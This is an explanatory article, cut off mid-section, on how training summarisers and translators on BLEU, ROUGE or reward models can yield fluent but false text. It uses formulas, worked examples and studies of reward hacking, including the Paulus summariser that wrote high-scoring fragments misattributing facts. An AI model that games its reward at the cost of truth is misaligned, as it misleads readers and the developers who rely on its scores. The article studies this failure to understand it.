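# How optimising text generators for BLEU, ROUGE and reward models can produce fluent but false text

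## The claim and its terms

Programs that summarise, translate or answer questions produce far more text than people can grade, so developers grade it with automatic scores. Some scores, called overlap metrics, count the words a machine's text shares with one a person wrote for the same purpose. The best known are BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries. Other scores come from a second neural network that has learned to predict human ratings. All of these are proxy scores, numbers that stand in for the quality people want. Developers first used them to compare finished systems, and later began training the generator, the system that writes the text, to raise them. A generator trained this way can learn whatever the score wrongly rewards, and may end up producing text that is fluent but false.

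*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a false summary scores higher than a true one. A chest X-ray report described a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The radiologist's summary began "pneumothorax is seen" and also mentioned fluid around both lungs. The paper compares two other summaries with it using ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. The summary that began "no pneumothorax is observed" scored 0.77, while one that correctly reported the pneumothorax scored 0.44. The false summary repeats nearly all of the radiologist's words and adds almost nothing, whereas the true one is five words longer than the radiologist's.

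The claim is that hard optimisation of a proxy score produces more text like the 0.77 summary. The X-ray example shows only that ROUGE-L can miss a "no", not what a generator would do after training on that score. When Zhang and colleagues trained a summariser to raise ROUGE-L, its summaries became more accurate. Their score on an automatic check of which clinical findings they reported rose from 55.9 to 63.2 on data from one hospital. Presumably a true summary usually shares more words with the radiologist's than a false one does.

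People still disagree about how far the claim holds for current systems. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count fabricated reasoning among the most harmful results of optimising a flawed score. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) says more cautiously that a flawed score may encourage plausible but unfaithful answers, and that the overall effect on false text is debated.

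### What an experiment has to show

An experiment supports the claim only if, as optimisation continues, the proxy score rises and the text becomes less truthful but stays fluent. If the score doesn't rise, the optimisation failed and any false text has some other cause. If the text is no less truthful than it was at the start, the generator was already that unreliable. If the text stops being fluent, it becomes gibberish, which doesn't mislead readers.

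Many of the famous failures show rising scores but not fluent, false text. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how training on overlap metrics led generators to write non-fluent text that scored very well. Those cases are good evidence that optimisation exploits flaws in a metric, but they provide little evidence about whether it produces believable falsehoods.

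Just as often, studies find fluent, false text without showing that optimising for a score caused it. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), a physician rated 100 machine summaries of medical trials from each of five systems. For one system, 90 summaries were fluent but only 40 agreed reasonably well with the facts in the human-written summary. The highest number that agreed for any system was 54. ROUGE-L was about the same for all five, so it did not reveal the problem. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports a similar check on news, in which 60 of 200 summaries contradicted or went beyond their articles. Neither study tests the claim, which would require measuring truth before and after the optimisation, or at several strengths of it.

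Two terms describe how optimising for a score can go wrong. Over-optimisation is optimisation past the point where real quality stops rising. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training score that keeps climbing while performance on the actual task eventually drops. Reward hacking is gaining score through features that don't make the text better. Neither term implies that the text is false, since a reward-hacked answer may just be long-winded. Both relate to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gehrmann credits the law to a 1984 work by the economist Charles Goodhart.

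### How a generator writes, and what likelihood training does

A generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a source text $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

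Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before step $t$. Nothing in this procedure checks a finished statement against the source. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an article reporting that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the vaccine "was rejected in 2019". Replacing "approved" with "rejected" after "was" changes one token and makes the sentence false, but leaves it equally fluent.

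Before applying a proxy score, developers use likelihood training, which adjusts the generator's $\theta$ to raise the probability of each word in human-written text. This is very good at teaching grammar and style, but less good at teaching which mistakes matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the objective doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym. If the human wrote "approved", the training loss depends only on the probability of "approved", not on whether the remaining probability is assigned to "authorised" or "rejected".

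Likelihood training produces fluent falsehoods even without a proxy score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this happens even when the training text contains no errors. Unlike spelling, a stranger's birthday follows no pattern that a generator can learn. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the generator should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after likelihood training.

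Likelihood training also encourages safe, generic sentences. The likelihood-trained summariser in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its X-ray summaries, whatever the X-ray showed, while radiologists wrote it in 17% of theirs. Score optimisation usually starts from a generator like this one, so training on even a crude score can improve it.

### Three ways to apply pressure

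Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to train on a score. The generator writes a complete output $\hat y$, the score $r(\hat y)$ comes back, and an update shifts the parameters according to how the output compares with some baseline $\bar r$:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(r(\hat y) - \bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$$

Training makes an output more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below it. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the baseline is the score of the summary the generator produces by always choosing the most probable next word.

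If the generator in the X-ray case samples the false summary (0.77) and its baseline is the true one (0.44), the false summary scores 0.33 higher. The update then raises the probability of the whole false summary, including the word "no", because a single score doesn't show which words raised it. Over thousands of reports such accidents may cancel out, but they do harm if one kind of error consistently scores too high.

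Developers usually add a brake. In current practice the training objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times a KL penalty, as Wang and colleagues write it (with the notation adapted):

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training inputs and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting generator. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(P_\theta(y \mid x)/P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over outputs that the new generator writes. If the new generator writes some text ten times as often as the old one did, that text incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, which a higher score must offset. A small $\beta$ therefore means strong pressure to raise the score. Stiennon and colleagues say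 the penalty keeps the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the scoring network was trained on.

The KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish because the starting generator almost never writes it. But the starting generator does write plausible errors. "No pneumothorax is observed" is an ordinary sentence in a radiology report, so a shift towards it may add very little to the penalty, even when it is false. The penalty should therefore make fluent errors more likely relative to gibberish, although it also limits how far the generator can drift in any direction. Earlier systems often kept fluency by mixing likelihood training into the objective, as Zhang and colleagues did, because training on the reward alone could make summaries harder to read.

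Best-of-N applies optimisation pressure without further training. The generator produces $N$ outputs for the same input, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Raising $N$ raises the pressure. Every candidate comes from the unchanged generator, so the selected output will normally be about as fluent as the others, but it may be more or less true.

People also apply pressure when they use scores to choose among finished models, training data or methods, even if no generator receives the score. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of those answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. A company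 that chose between them by accuracy would pick the model that makes more false statements. Learned scores can mislead developers in the same way. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that automatic scores for faithfulness relied on word overlap, which led to errors in choosing between systems.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

"Truth falls" can mean that text becomes less faithful or less factual. A text is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in a news article is faithful but not factual. Hallucination covers both content that the source doesn't support and content that is false of the world.

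Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, divide unfaithful content into two types. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article dates it to 2019. An extrinsic error is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a summary that includes "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" when the article doesn't mention China.

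That added sentence may well be true. Li and colleagues cite research on machine summaries in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities were factual. If optimisation leads a summariser to add more background knowledge, its rate of unfaithful content goes up while the number of false statements may hardly change. Counting only unsupported content therefore can't show whether optimisation produces more false statements.

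The meaning of "hallucination" also varies by task. According to Ji and colleagues, most translation researchers use the word only for output that is completely unconnected to the source sentence, so a mistranslated date wouldn't count. Open questions may have no source text, in which case only factuality can be measured.

### Two kinds of overconfidence

One common explanation for fluent false text is "overconfidence in spurious correlations". The phrase is ambiguous because either the scorer or the generator could be overconfident.

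Confidence is easiest to judge through calibration, the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A system can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

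Scorer overconfidence means that the proxy score rates bad text as certainly good. For a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of outputs, the difference between two scores measures this certainty. It is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring output. A difference of 3 corresponds to about 95% confidence. If people choose that output only half the time, the reward model is overconfident, but reinforcement learning will still push the generator toward the higher-scoring text.

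A likely source of such mistakes is a spurious correlation, where a feature goes with high ratings in the data without causing quality. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* reports that simple features such as length and word overlap agreed with human judgments about as well as several learned scores. The learned scores also correlated more strongly with those features than the human ratings did.

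Generator overconfidence means that the generator states or implies more certainty than its accuracy warrants. It can occur without a faulty scorer. For example, if nearly everyone with a certain surname in the training text comes from one country, a generator may name that country without qualification for someone born elsewhere. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used controlled experiments to study errors that arise from correlations. It found that generators often make these errors with high confidence and that common detection methods miss them. The errors also persisted in larger models and after training to decline uncertain questions.

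Researchers measure scorer overconfidence by comparing scores with careful human judgments of the same texts. They measure generator overconfidence by comparing the generator's confidence with its record of right and wrong answers. Scorer overconfidence can contribute to generator overconfidence since, as Gehrmann notes, reward models may give higher scores to answers that sound more confident. But a scorer can instead greatly overrate long, heavily hedged answers, and a generator trained on it would learn to pad and hedge rather than bluff.

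## BLEU and ROUGE become training targets, 2002 to 2018

Before BLEU, people could take weeks or months to evaluate a translation system, but its developers changed it daily and wanted to know whether each change had helped. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU, an automatic substitute that scores a machine translation by how close it is to professional human translations. Two years later Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, which scores summaries in much the same way. By then developers had begun tuning translation systems to raise BLEU, and from 2015 they trained neural generators directly on both scores.

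### How the scores work

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4 it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the machine's n-grams that also appear in a human reference translation:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \min\big(\text{count}_C(g),\ \text{ref}_C(g)\big)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \text{count}_C(g)}$$

The sums run over every machine translation $C$ in the test set and every distinct n-gram $g$ in it. $\text{count}_C(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the translation, and $\text{ref}_C(g)$ is the most times it occurs in any one reference for the same sentence. Taking the smaller of these two numbers is called clipping, and it stops a system from raising its score by repeating words. Papineni and colleagues give the example of an output that repeats "the" seven times when the reference is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of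 the output appears in the reference, so the precision without clipping would be 7/7. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping reduces the precision to 2/7.

Precision alone would still favour very short output. A translation that consists only of "of the" gets full marks for single words and pairs if some reference contains that phrase. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which depends on the total length $c$ of the machine's translations and the total length $r$ of the references (where a sentence has several references, the one closest in length counts):

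$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Output half as long as the references keeps only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its score. BLEU multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big) = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

A geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero. A text with no matching run of four words therefore scores zero even if some of its single words match, unless the software adds a correction.

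ROUGE-1 looks only at single words. Let $m$ be the number of matching words, clipped as in BLEU, and let $|y|$ and $|y^*|$ be the lengths of the machine's summary and the reference. Then $m/|y|$ is the precision and $m/|y^*|$ is the recall, the share of the reference that the summary recovers. Work on neural summarisers usually reports the harmonic mean of the two. ROUGE-L has the same form, but replaces $m$ with $\ell$, the length of the longest shared word sequence:

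$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{|y| + |y^*|} \qquad\qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{|y| + |y^*|}$$

### A worked example

Suppose the human reference is "The court rejected the appeal on Monday and upheld the fine". One system writes "The court accepted the appeal on Monday and upheld the fine", which is false. Another writes "Judges turned down the challenge, so the penalty stands", which is true.

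The false sentence shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, all in the same order, so both ROUGE scores are $20/22$, or 0.91. In BLEU the wrong word spoils every n-gram that contains it. That leaves matches for 10 of 11 single words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 5 of 8 runs of four. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \Big(\tfrac{10}{11} \cdot \tfrac{8}{10} \cdot \tfrac{6}{9} \cdot \tfrac{5}{8}\Big)^{1/4} \approx 0.74$$

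The true sentence has nine words, and only two of them, each "the", match the reference. Its ROUGE scores are both $4/20$, or 0.20. None of its word pairs match, so its BLEU is 0.

| Machine output | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court accepted the appeal on Monday and upheld the fine | No | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| The court dismissed the appeal on Monday and upheld the fine | Yes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
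| Judges turned down the challenge, so the penalty stands | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The "dismissed" sentence gets the same scores as the "accepted" one, because each has one word that the reference lacks. But a generator that uses the reference's own word, "rejected", scores a perfect 1 on all three measures, so overlap does reward a true sentence as long as it uses the reference's words.

Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU misjudges single sentences. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that BLEU only has to agree with people on average over a whole test set, because such accidents affect all systems alike and cancel out when developers compare them. They checked this with five sets of English translations from Chinese, three by commercial programs and two by people. Over 500 sentences, the programs scored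 between 0.05 and 0.09, and the human translators scored 0.19 and 0.26. Human judges ranked the five in the same order. Half of the judges rated only readability and fluency, though, so part of this evidence doesn't concern accuracy.

The better of the two human translators, a native English speaker, scored 0.26, while the false sentence about the court scores 0.74. Scores for one sentence and for a test set aren't strictly comparable, but a near-copy with a serious error can score far higher than an ordinary competent translation. The averaging argument also assumes that chance differences in wording affect all systems equally, which becomes doubtful once only some systems have learned to write like the references.

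### Tuning a handful of weights

The first systems that developers tuned to BLEU had little room to exploit it. Statistical translation systems of the early 2000s chose among candidate translations by adding up scores from separate components. One component rated how well the phrases corresponded, for example, while another rated how natural the output sounded and another its length. The system picked the candidate with the highest weighted total:

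$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, h_k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $h_k$ is the score from component $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the weight on that score. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) set these weights so that the translations the system ranked highest did as well as possible on the evaluation metric itself.

The procedure starts with a list of candidate translations for each sentence in a small tuning set and changes one weight at a time. As that weight changes, each candidate's total score follows a straight line, so the top-scoring candidate for a sentence can change only where two lines cross. BLEU stays constant between crossings, so the program can calculate it for every interval, choose a weight from the interval with the highest BLEU and go on to the next weight. When the weights stop changing, the program generates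 new candidates and repeats the process.

Such tuning can shift a system towards longer output or more natural phrasing, but it can't teach the system anything new to write. The method still quickly became standard. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Neubig and Watanabe's survey of twelve years of this work, describes it as a fundamental part of virtually all modern statistical systems.

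In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn warned that the field relied on BLEU too heavily. They argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One of their examples, an 18-token sentence about a man on his way to a plane for Miami, contains 10 pairs of adjacent words that match a reference. Cutting the sentence wherever a pair doesn't match leaves eight pieces, which can be arranged in $8! = 40{,}320$ ways without lowering the score, though almost all of the results are nonsense. BLEU also gives every word equal weight, so leaving out a name lowers the score no more than leaving out "the".

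Callison-Burch and colleagues found failures in real output as well as in artificially shuffled sentences. In one reference translation from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, an Iranian named Kharazi would boycott a conference. A system that ranked second by BLEU produced a garbled sentence that left out the boycott. Another entry translated it as "will not attend" and kept all the information. The garbled sentence matched 27 single words and 10 four-word runs, similar to the good sentence's 24 and 12. Judges rated how much of the meaning survived on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the garbled sentence a 3 and a 2 and the good one a 5 and a 4.

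The entry containing the good sentence ranked first with the judges and sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same data, and most had weights tuned on BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of meaning. When Callison-Burch and colleagues included the edited entry, the figure fell to 14%.

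This looks like over-optimisation, since the systems tuned on BLEU scored high relative to their quality, but BLEU may also undervalue any translation with unusual wording, whether or not its rivals were tuned on the score. The same ambiguity affects a second comparison, in which BLEU greatly underestimated Systran, a translator based on hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems. Neither case compares the same system before and after tuning, so neither can distinguish a flaw in the measurement from damage done by optimisation.

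### Training neural generators on whole outputs

Training can change all of a neural generator's parameters, not just a few weights, so using a metric as the training target can affect far more of the system. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues introduced sequence-level training, which uses reinforcement learning to raise a metric's score for whole outputs. Reinforcement learning was necessary because BLEU and ROUGE are calculated by counting matches. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the count the same, so ordinary gradient-based training has no gradient to follow.

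Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, give two reasons why likelihood training alone falls short on metrics such as ROUGE. The first is exposure bias. During likelihood training, the generator predicts each word from the correct human-written words before it, but in use it has to continue from its own output. After an early mistake, it is continuing from text unlike any it was trained on, which can lead to further errors. The second reason is that a source usually has many good summaries. ROUGE allows for some reordering and rephrasing, but likelihood training doesn't.

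Minimum risk training, which Shiqi Shen and colleagues brought to neural translation in 2016, compares several outputs for the same source. The generator minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^*) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{y \in S(x)} Q_{\theta,\alpha}(y \mid x)\,\big[-r(y, y^*)\big]$$

$$Q_{\theta,\alpha}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

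$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, which pairs sources $x$ with their references $y^*$, and $S(x)$ is a set of outputs the generator sampled for $x$. The reward $r(y, y^*)$ is the metric, such as a sentence-level BLEU score. The minus sign turns a high reward into a low loss. $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is, as before, the probability of the whole output. $Q$ rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the sample, and $y'$ stands for each output in turn.

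The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the original probabilities count. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, use samples of 20 and an $\alpha$ of 0.005, which they describe as common settings. At that value, an output 1,000 times as probable as another gets only about 1.035 times the weight, so unlikely outputs count almost as much in training as likely ones.

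If the sample for the court case contains only the false sentence (BLEU 0.74) and the true paraphrase (BLEU 0), with equal weights, the loss is $-0.37$. Giving the false sentence 90% of the weight lowers the loss to $-0.67$, so training shifts weight towards it. If the sample also contains the exact reference, which scores 1, training favours the reference over both.

Self-critical training, which Steven Rennie and colleagues developed for image captions in 2016, needs only two outputs per source. Ranzato's method had needed an extra component to predict the expected score. Rennie's replaces that prediction with the score of the generator's own most obvious answer. In the form that Paulus and colleagues use, the loss is

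$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(y^g) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

The generator produces $y^s$ by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, and $y^g$ by always taking the most probable token. The function $r$ scores each output against the reference. The sum is the log probability of the whole sampled output. If the sample scores higher than the greedy output, the bracket is negative, and lowering the loss means making the sample more probable. In the court example, a generator whose greedy output is the false sentence (ROUGE-L 0.91) might sample the true paraphrase (0.20). The bracket is then $+0.71$, and the update makes the true sentence less probable. Such cases don't necessarily outweigh the rest, since Zhang and colleagues' X-ray summariser became more accurate with this method.

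### Google's translation system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would notice the gains from reinforcement learning. They first trained their generators by likelihood until the generators stopped improving, then refined them with a reward close to BLEU while keeping a small amount of likelihood training.

They used a BLEU variant called GLEU as the reward because BLEU works poorly on single sentences. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. In the worked example, it would still score the false court sentence above the true paraphrase, at 0.76 to 0.05. The generator drew 15 outputs for each source, and their average reward served as the baseline.

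On English-to-French, refinement raised the average BLEU of single models from 38.95 to 39.92 (on a scale of 0 to 100). On English-to-German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data used to decide when to stop training, but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data. For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues combined eight English-to-French models into one system. People who knew both languages rated 500 examples from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect in meaning and grammar).

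| English-to-French system | BLEU | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, while the human rating barely changed, falling by 0.02. Wu and colleagues suggest that 500 examples may have been too few, that raters may not notice such a small BLEU gain, and that BLEU may not match how people judge translation quality.

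Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. If that rate roughly held, another 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 rating points. A gain that small would be easy to miss with 500 examples, so the experiment is weak evidence that BLEU had stopped tracking quality, and even weaker evidence that optimising for it did harm.

Some of what the generator learned from the reward was probably useful. When searching for the best translation, Google's system adjusted scores for length and penalised leaving parts of the source untranslated. On the English-to-French development data, these adjustments raised the likelihood-trained model's BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, but raised that of the model refined with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2. Wu and colleagues explain that the refined model had already learned not to translate too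 little or too much of the source. This was an improvement, but the simple search adjustments achieved much of it without reinforcement learning. Google left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data because the French result cast doubt on whether it improved anything except BLEU.

### A summariser that people liked less

Google's raters saw almost no difference. When Paulus and colleagues trained a news summariser on ROUGE-L alone, people saw a large one, and it was for the worse. The generator first went through likelihood training on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Paulus and colleagues then continued training in two ways, either with the self-critical loss alone or with a mixture of the two losses:

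$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}$ is the likelihood loss, the negative log probability of the human summary. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984. Because $\gamma$ also makes up for the different sizes of the two losses, this value doesn't mean that the likelihood loss had almost no influence.

The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen test articles. Five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The workers saw the article and the competing summaries side by side, without knowing which system had written each summary.

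| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward mixed with likelihood | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone clearly led to over-optimisation. ROUGE-1 rose by almost three points while readability fell by more than a third. Relevance also fell, which is more surprising because ROUGE is supposed to measure whether a summary has the right content.

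One of their sample summaries shows how this can happen. The article reports that the racing driver Jenson Button couldn't start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary from reward-only training begins with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It still has a higher ROUGE-1 score (50.00) than the summaries from likelihood training alone (41.58) and mixed training (44.00), which both consist almost entirely of complete sentences.

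The formula for ROUGE-L helps explain why fragments can score well. An extra word lengthens the summary, which lowers the score slightly, but it may also extend the match with the reference. On average, the word raises the score if its chance of extending the match is more than half the current score, so a summary scoring 0.40 gains from any word with more than a 20% chance. Common words and names from the article can easily exceed that, and ROUGE-L doesn't require them to form a sentence. A ROUGE-2 reward, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, had a similar problem. When Paulus and colleagues tried it, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

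The broken summary is also false in places. It includes "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", although Button never started the race. In the human summary, Lewis Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" Rosberg. Giving Hamilton's achievement to Button lowers the score very little, since the words that follow still match in the right order.

Mixing in likelihood training largely repaired the writing. The mixture lost about 1.3 of the ROUGE-1 points gained from the reward, but human raters scored it highest of the three models. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, it kept nearly all of the gain, with a ROUGE-1 of 47.03, compared with 47.22 for the reward alone and 44.26 for the comparable likelihood-trained model. The likelihood loss presumably acts here much as a KL penalty does.

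But the summaries can still be false. In the Button example, the mixed summary contains the readable but false sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". For the same article, likelihood training alone also produced a fluent but unsupported claim that Button had been in Azerbaijan for the first time since 2013. One article can't show which kind of training produces more of these errors, and the crowd workers didn't rate accuracy.

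### Does the reward cause the gains?

Training with a BLEU reward can pass BLEU's flaws to a translation system only if the reward influences what the system learns. Choshen and colleagues questioned whether it does. They trained a German-to-English system with a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

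They suspect that the gain came from a "peakiness effect", in which training makes a generator's favourite words even more probable whatever the reward. Suppose the generator gives its top word a probability of 0.9. With a constant reward, each time it samples that word, the update raises the word's internal score by an amount proportional to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Each time it samples something else, the update lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.9. Over many samples these changes cancel:

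$$0.9 \times 0.1 \;-\; 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

But a translation model rarely encounters the same source sentence and opening words more than a few times during training, so it usually samples only the top word and makes only the small upward change. In the experiment with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the generator's next-word probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82, which means the probabilities were less spread out over different words. Concentrating on the most likely words may improve a generator's BLEU score even if it has learned nothing from the BLEU reward.

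Choshen and colleagues also ran simulations in which one word earned the highest reward but wasn't the generator's first choice. Reinforcement learning moved that word to first place within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second. When it started below fourth place, it hardly moved even after a million steps, because the generator almost never sampled it and so couldn't learn that it earned a high reward. In the real translation system, when the reference's word wasn't the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

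This would limit the harm a bad reward can do as well as the good, because a translator that barely responds to BLEU can't learn much from BLEU's errors. The constant-reward result doesn't carry over directly to the Google and Paulus experiments, because both subtract a baseline. In self-critical training with a constant reward, the bracket $r(y^g) - r(y^s)$ is always zero, so the generator doesn't change. The summariser also began ending its summaries in fragments, which looks much more like a response to ROUGE-L than a stronger preference for words it already favoured.

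Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the tests with baselines, more varied sampling and a second setting. They started with a translator already trained on the same kind of text as the test. The best method, minimum risk training, improved it by only about half a BLEU point, and a constant reward did not improve it at all. They suggest this small margin may explain why a constant reward had looked as good as a real one.

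They then adapted a translation model to a kind of text it hadn't trained on, where it had much more to learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a BLEU reward raised its score from 20.35 to 22.62. Subtracting an average baseline and sampling less randomly brought it to 25.02, and minimum risk training reached 27.08. Training with a constant reward increased the probability of the top word more than any of the BLEU-rewarded methods did, but the score stayed at 20.35, so peakiness alone didn't raise BLEU.

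In their reply, Kiegeland and Kreutzer make a good case that the reward matters, especially when a model still has a lot to learn. But they used BLEU as both the reward and the test, so their results don't show that the translations got better in ways people would notice. They also suggest that training a translation model on its own output might make it hallucinate less. Their results are compatible with Google's. A BLEU reward can do little to improve a model that has plenty of suitable training data, though it probably does little harm either.

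### Where the scores stand in 2026

Learned metrics and reward models have since largely replaced BLEU and ROUGE as training targets, partly because an overlap metric needs a human-written reference for every training input. An open-ended request has no single right answer to serve as that reference, but a reward model can score any output without one. Stiennon and colleagues made this change for summaries in 2020, when they trained on human preferences instead of ROUGE.

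BLEU and ROUGE have lasted longer as evaluation metrics than as training targets, mainly because they take little compute and allow comparison with older results. *ROUGE Metric*, a guide from the AI evaluation vendor Galileo, still calls ROUGE the most widely reported summarisation metric more than two decades after its introduction, though this is the vendor's description rather than a survey finding. The guide recommends pairing ROUGE with a metric that compares meaning and with a language model as a judge.

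## Whether training on overlap metrics made text false

Google's raters and the crowd workers who judged Paulus's summariser didn't count false statements, so neither experiment could show whether training on a metric had made text less true. In 2018 researchers began to count false content directly. They found that most image captioners trained on an overlap metric invented more objects, but a radiology summariser and a translation system became more reliable. Much false text also came from the training data, with no metric involved.

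### Objects that aren't in the picture

A captioner generates text from a picture. By 2018, developers commonly trained captioners first on likelihood and then on CIDEr, using the self-critical method for the second stage. CIDEr is an overlap metric that turns each caption into a list of n-gram weights, with lower weights for n-grams that are common across the dataset. The score is the average cosine similarity between the machine caption's list and the lists for several human captions of the same picture.

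Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR that checks captions against the picture's contents. It has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

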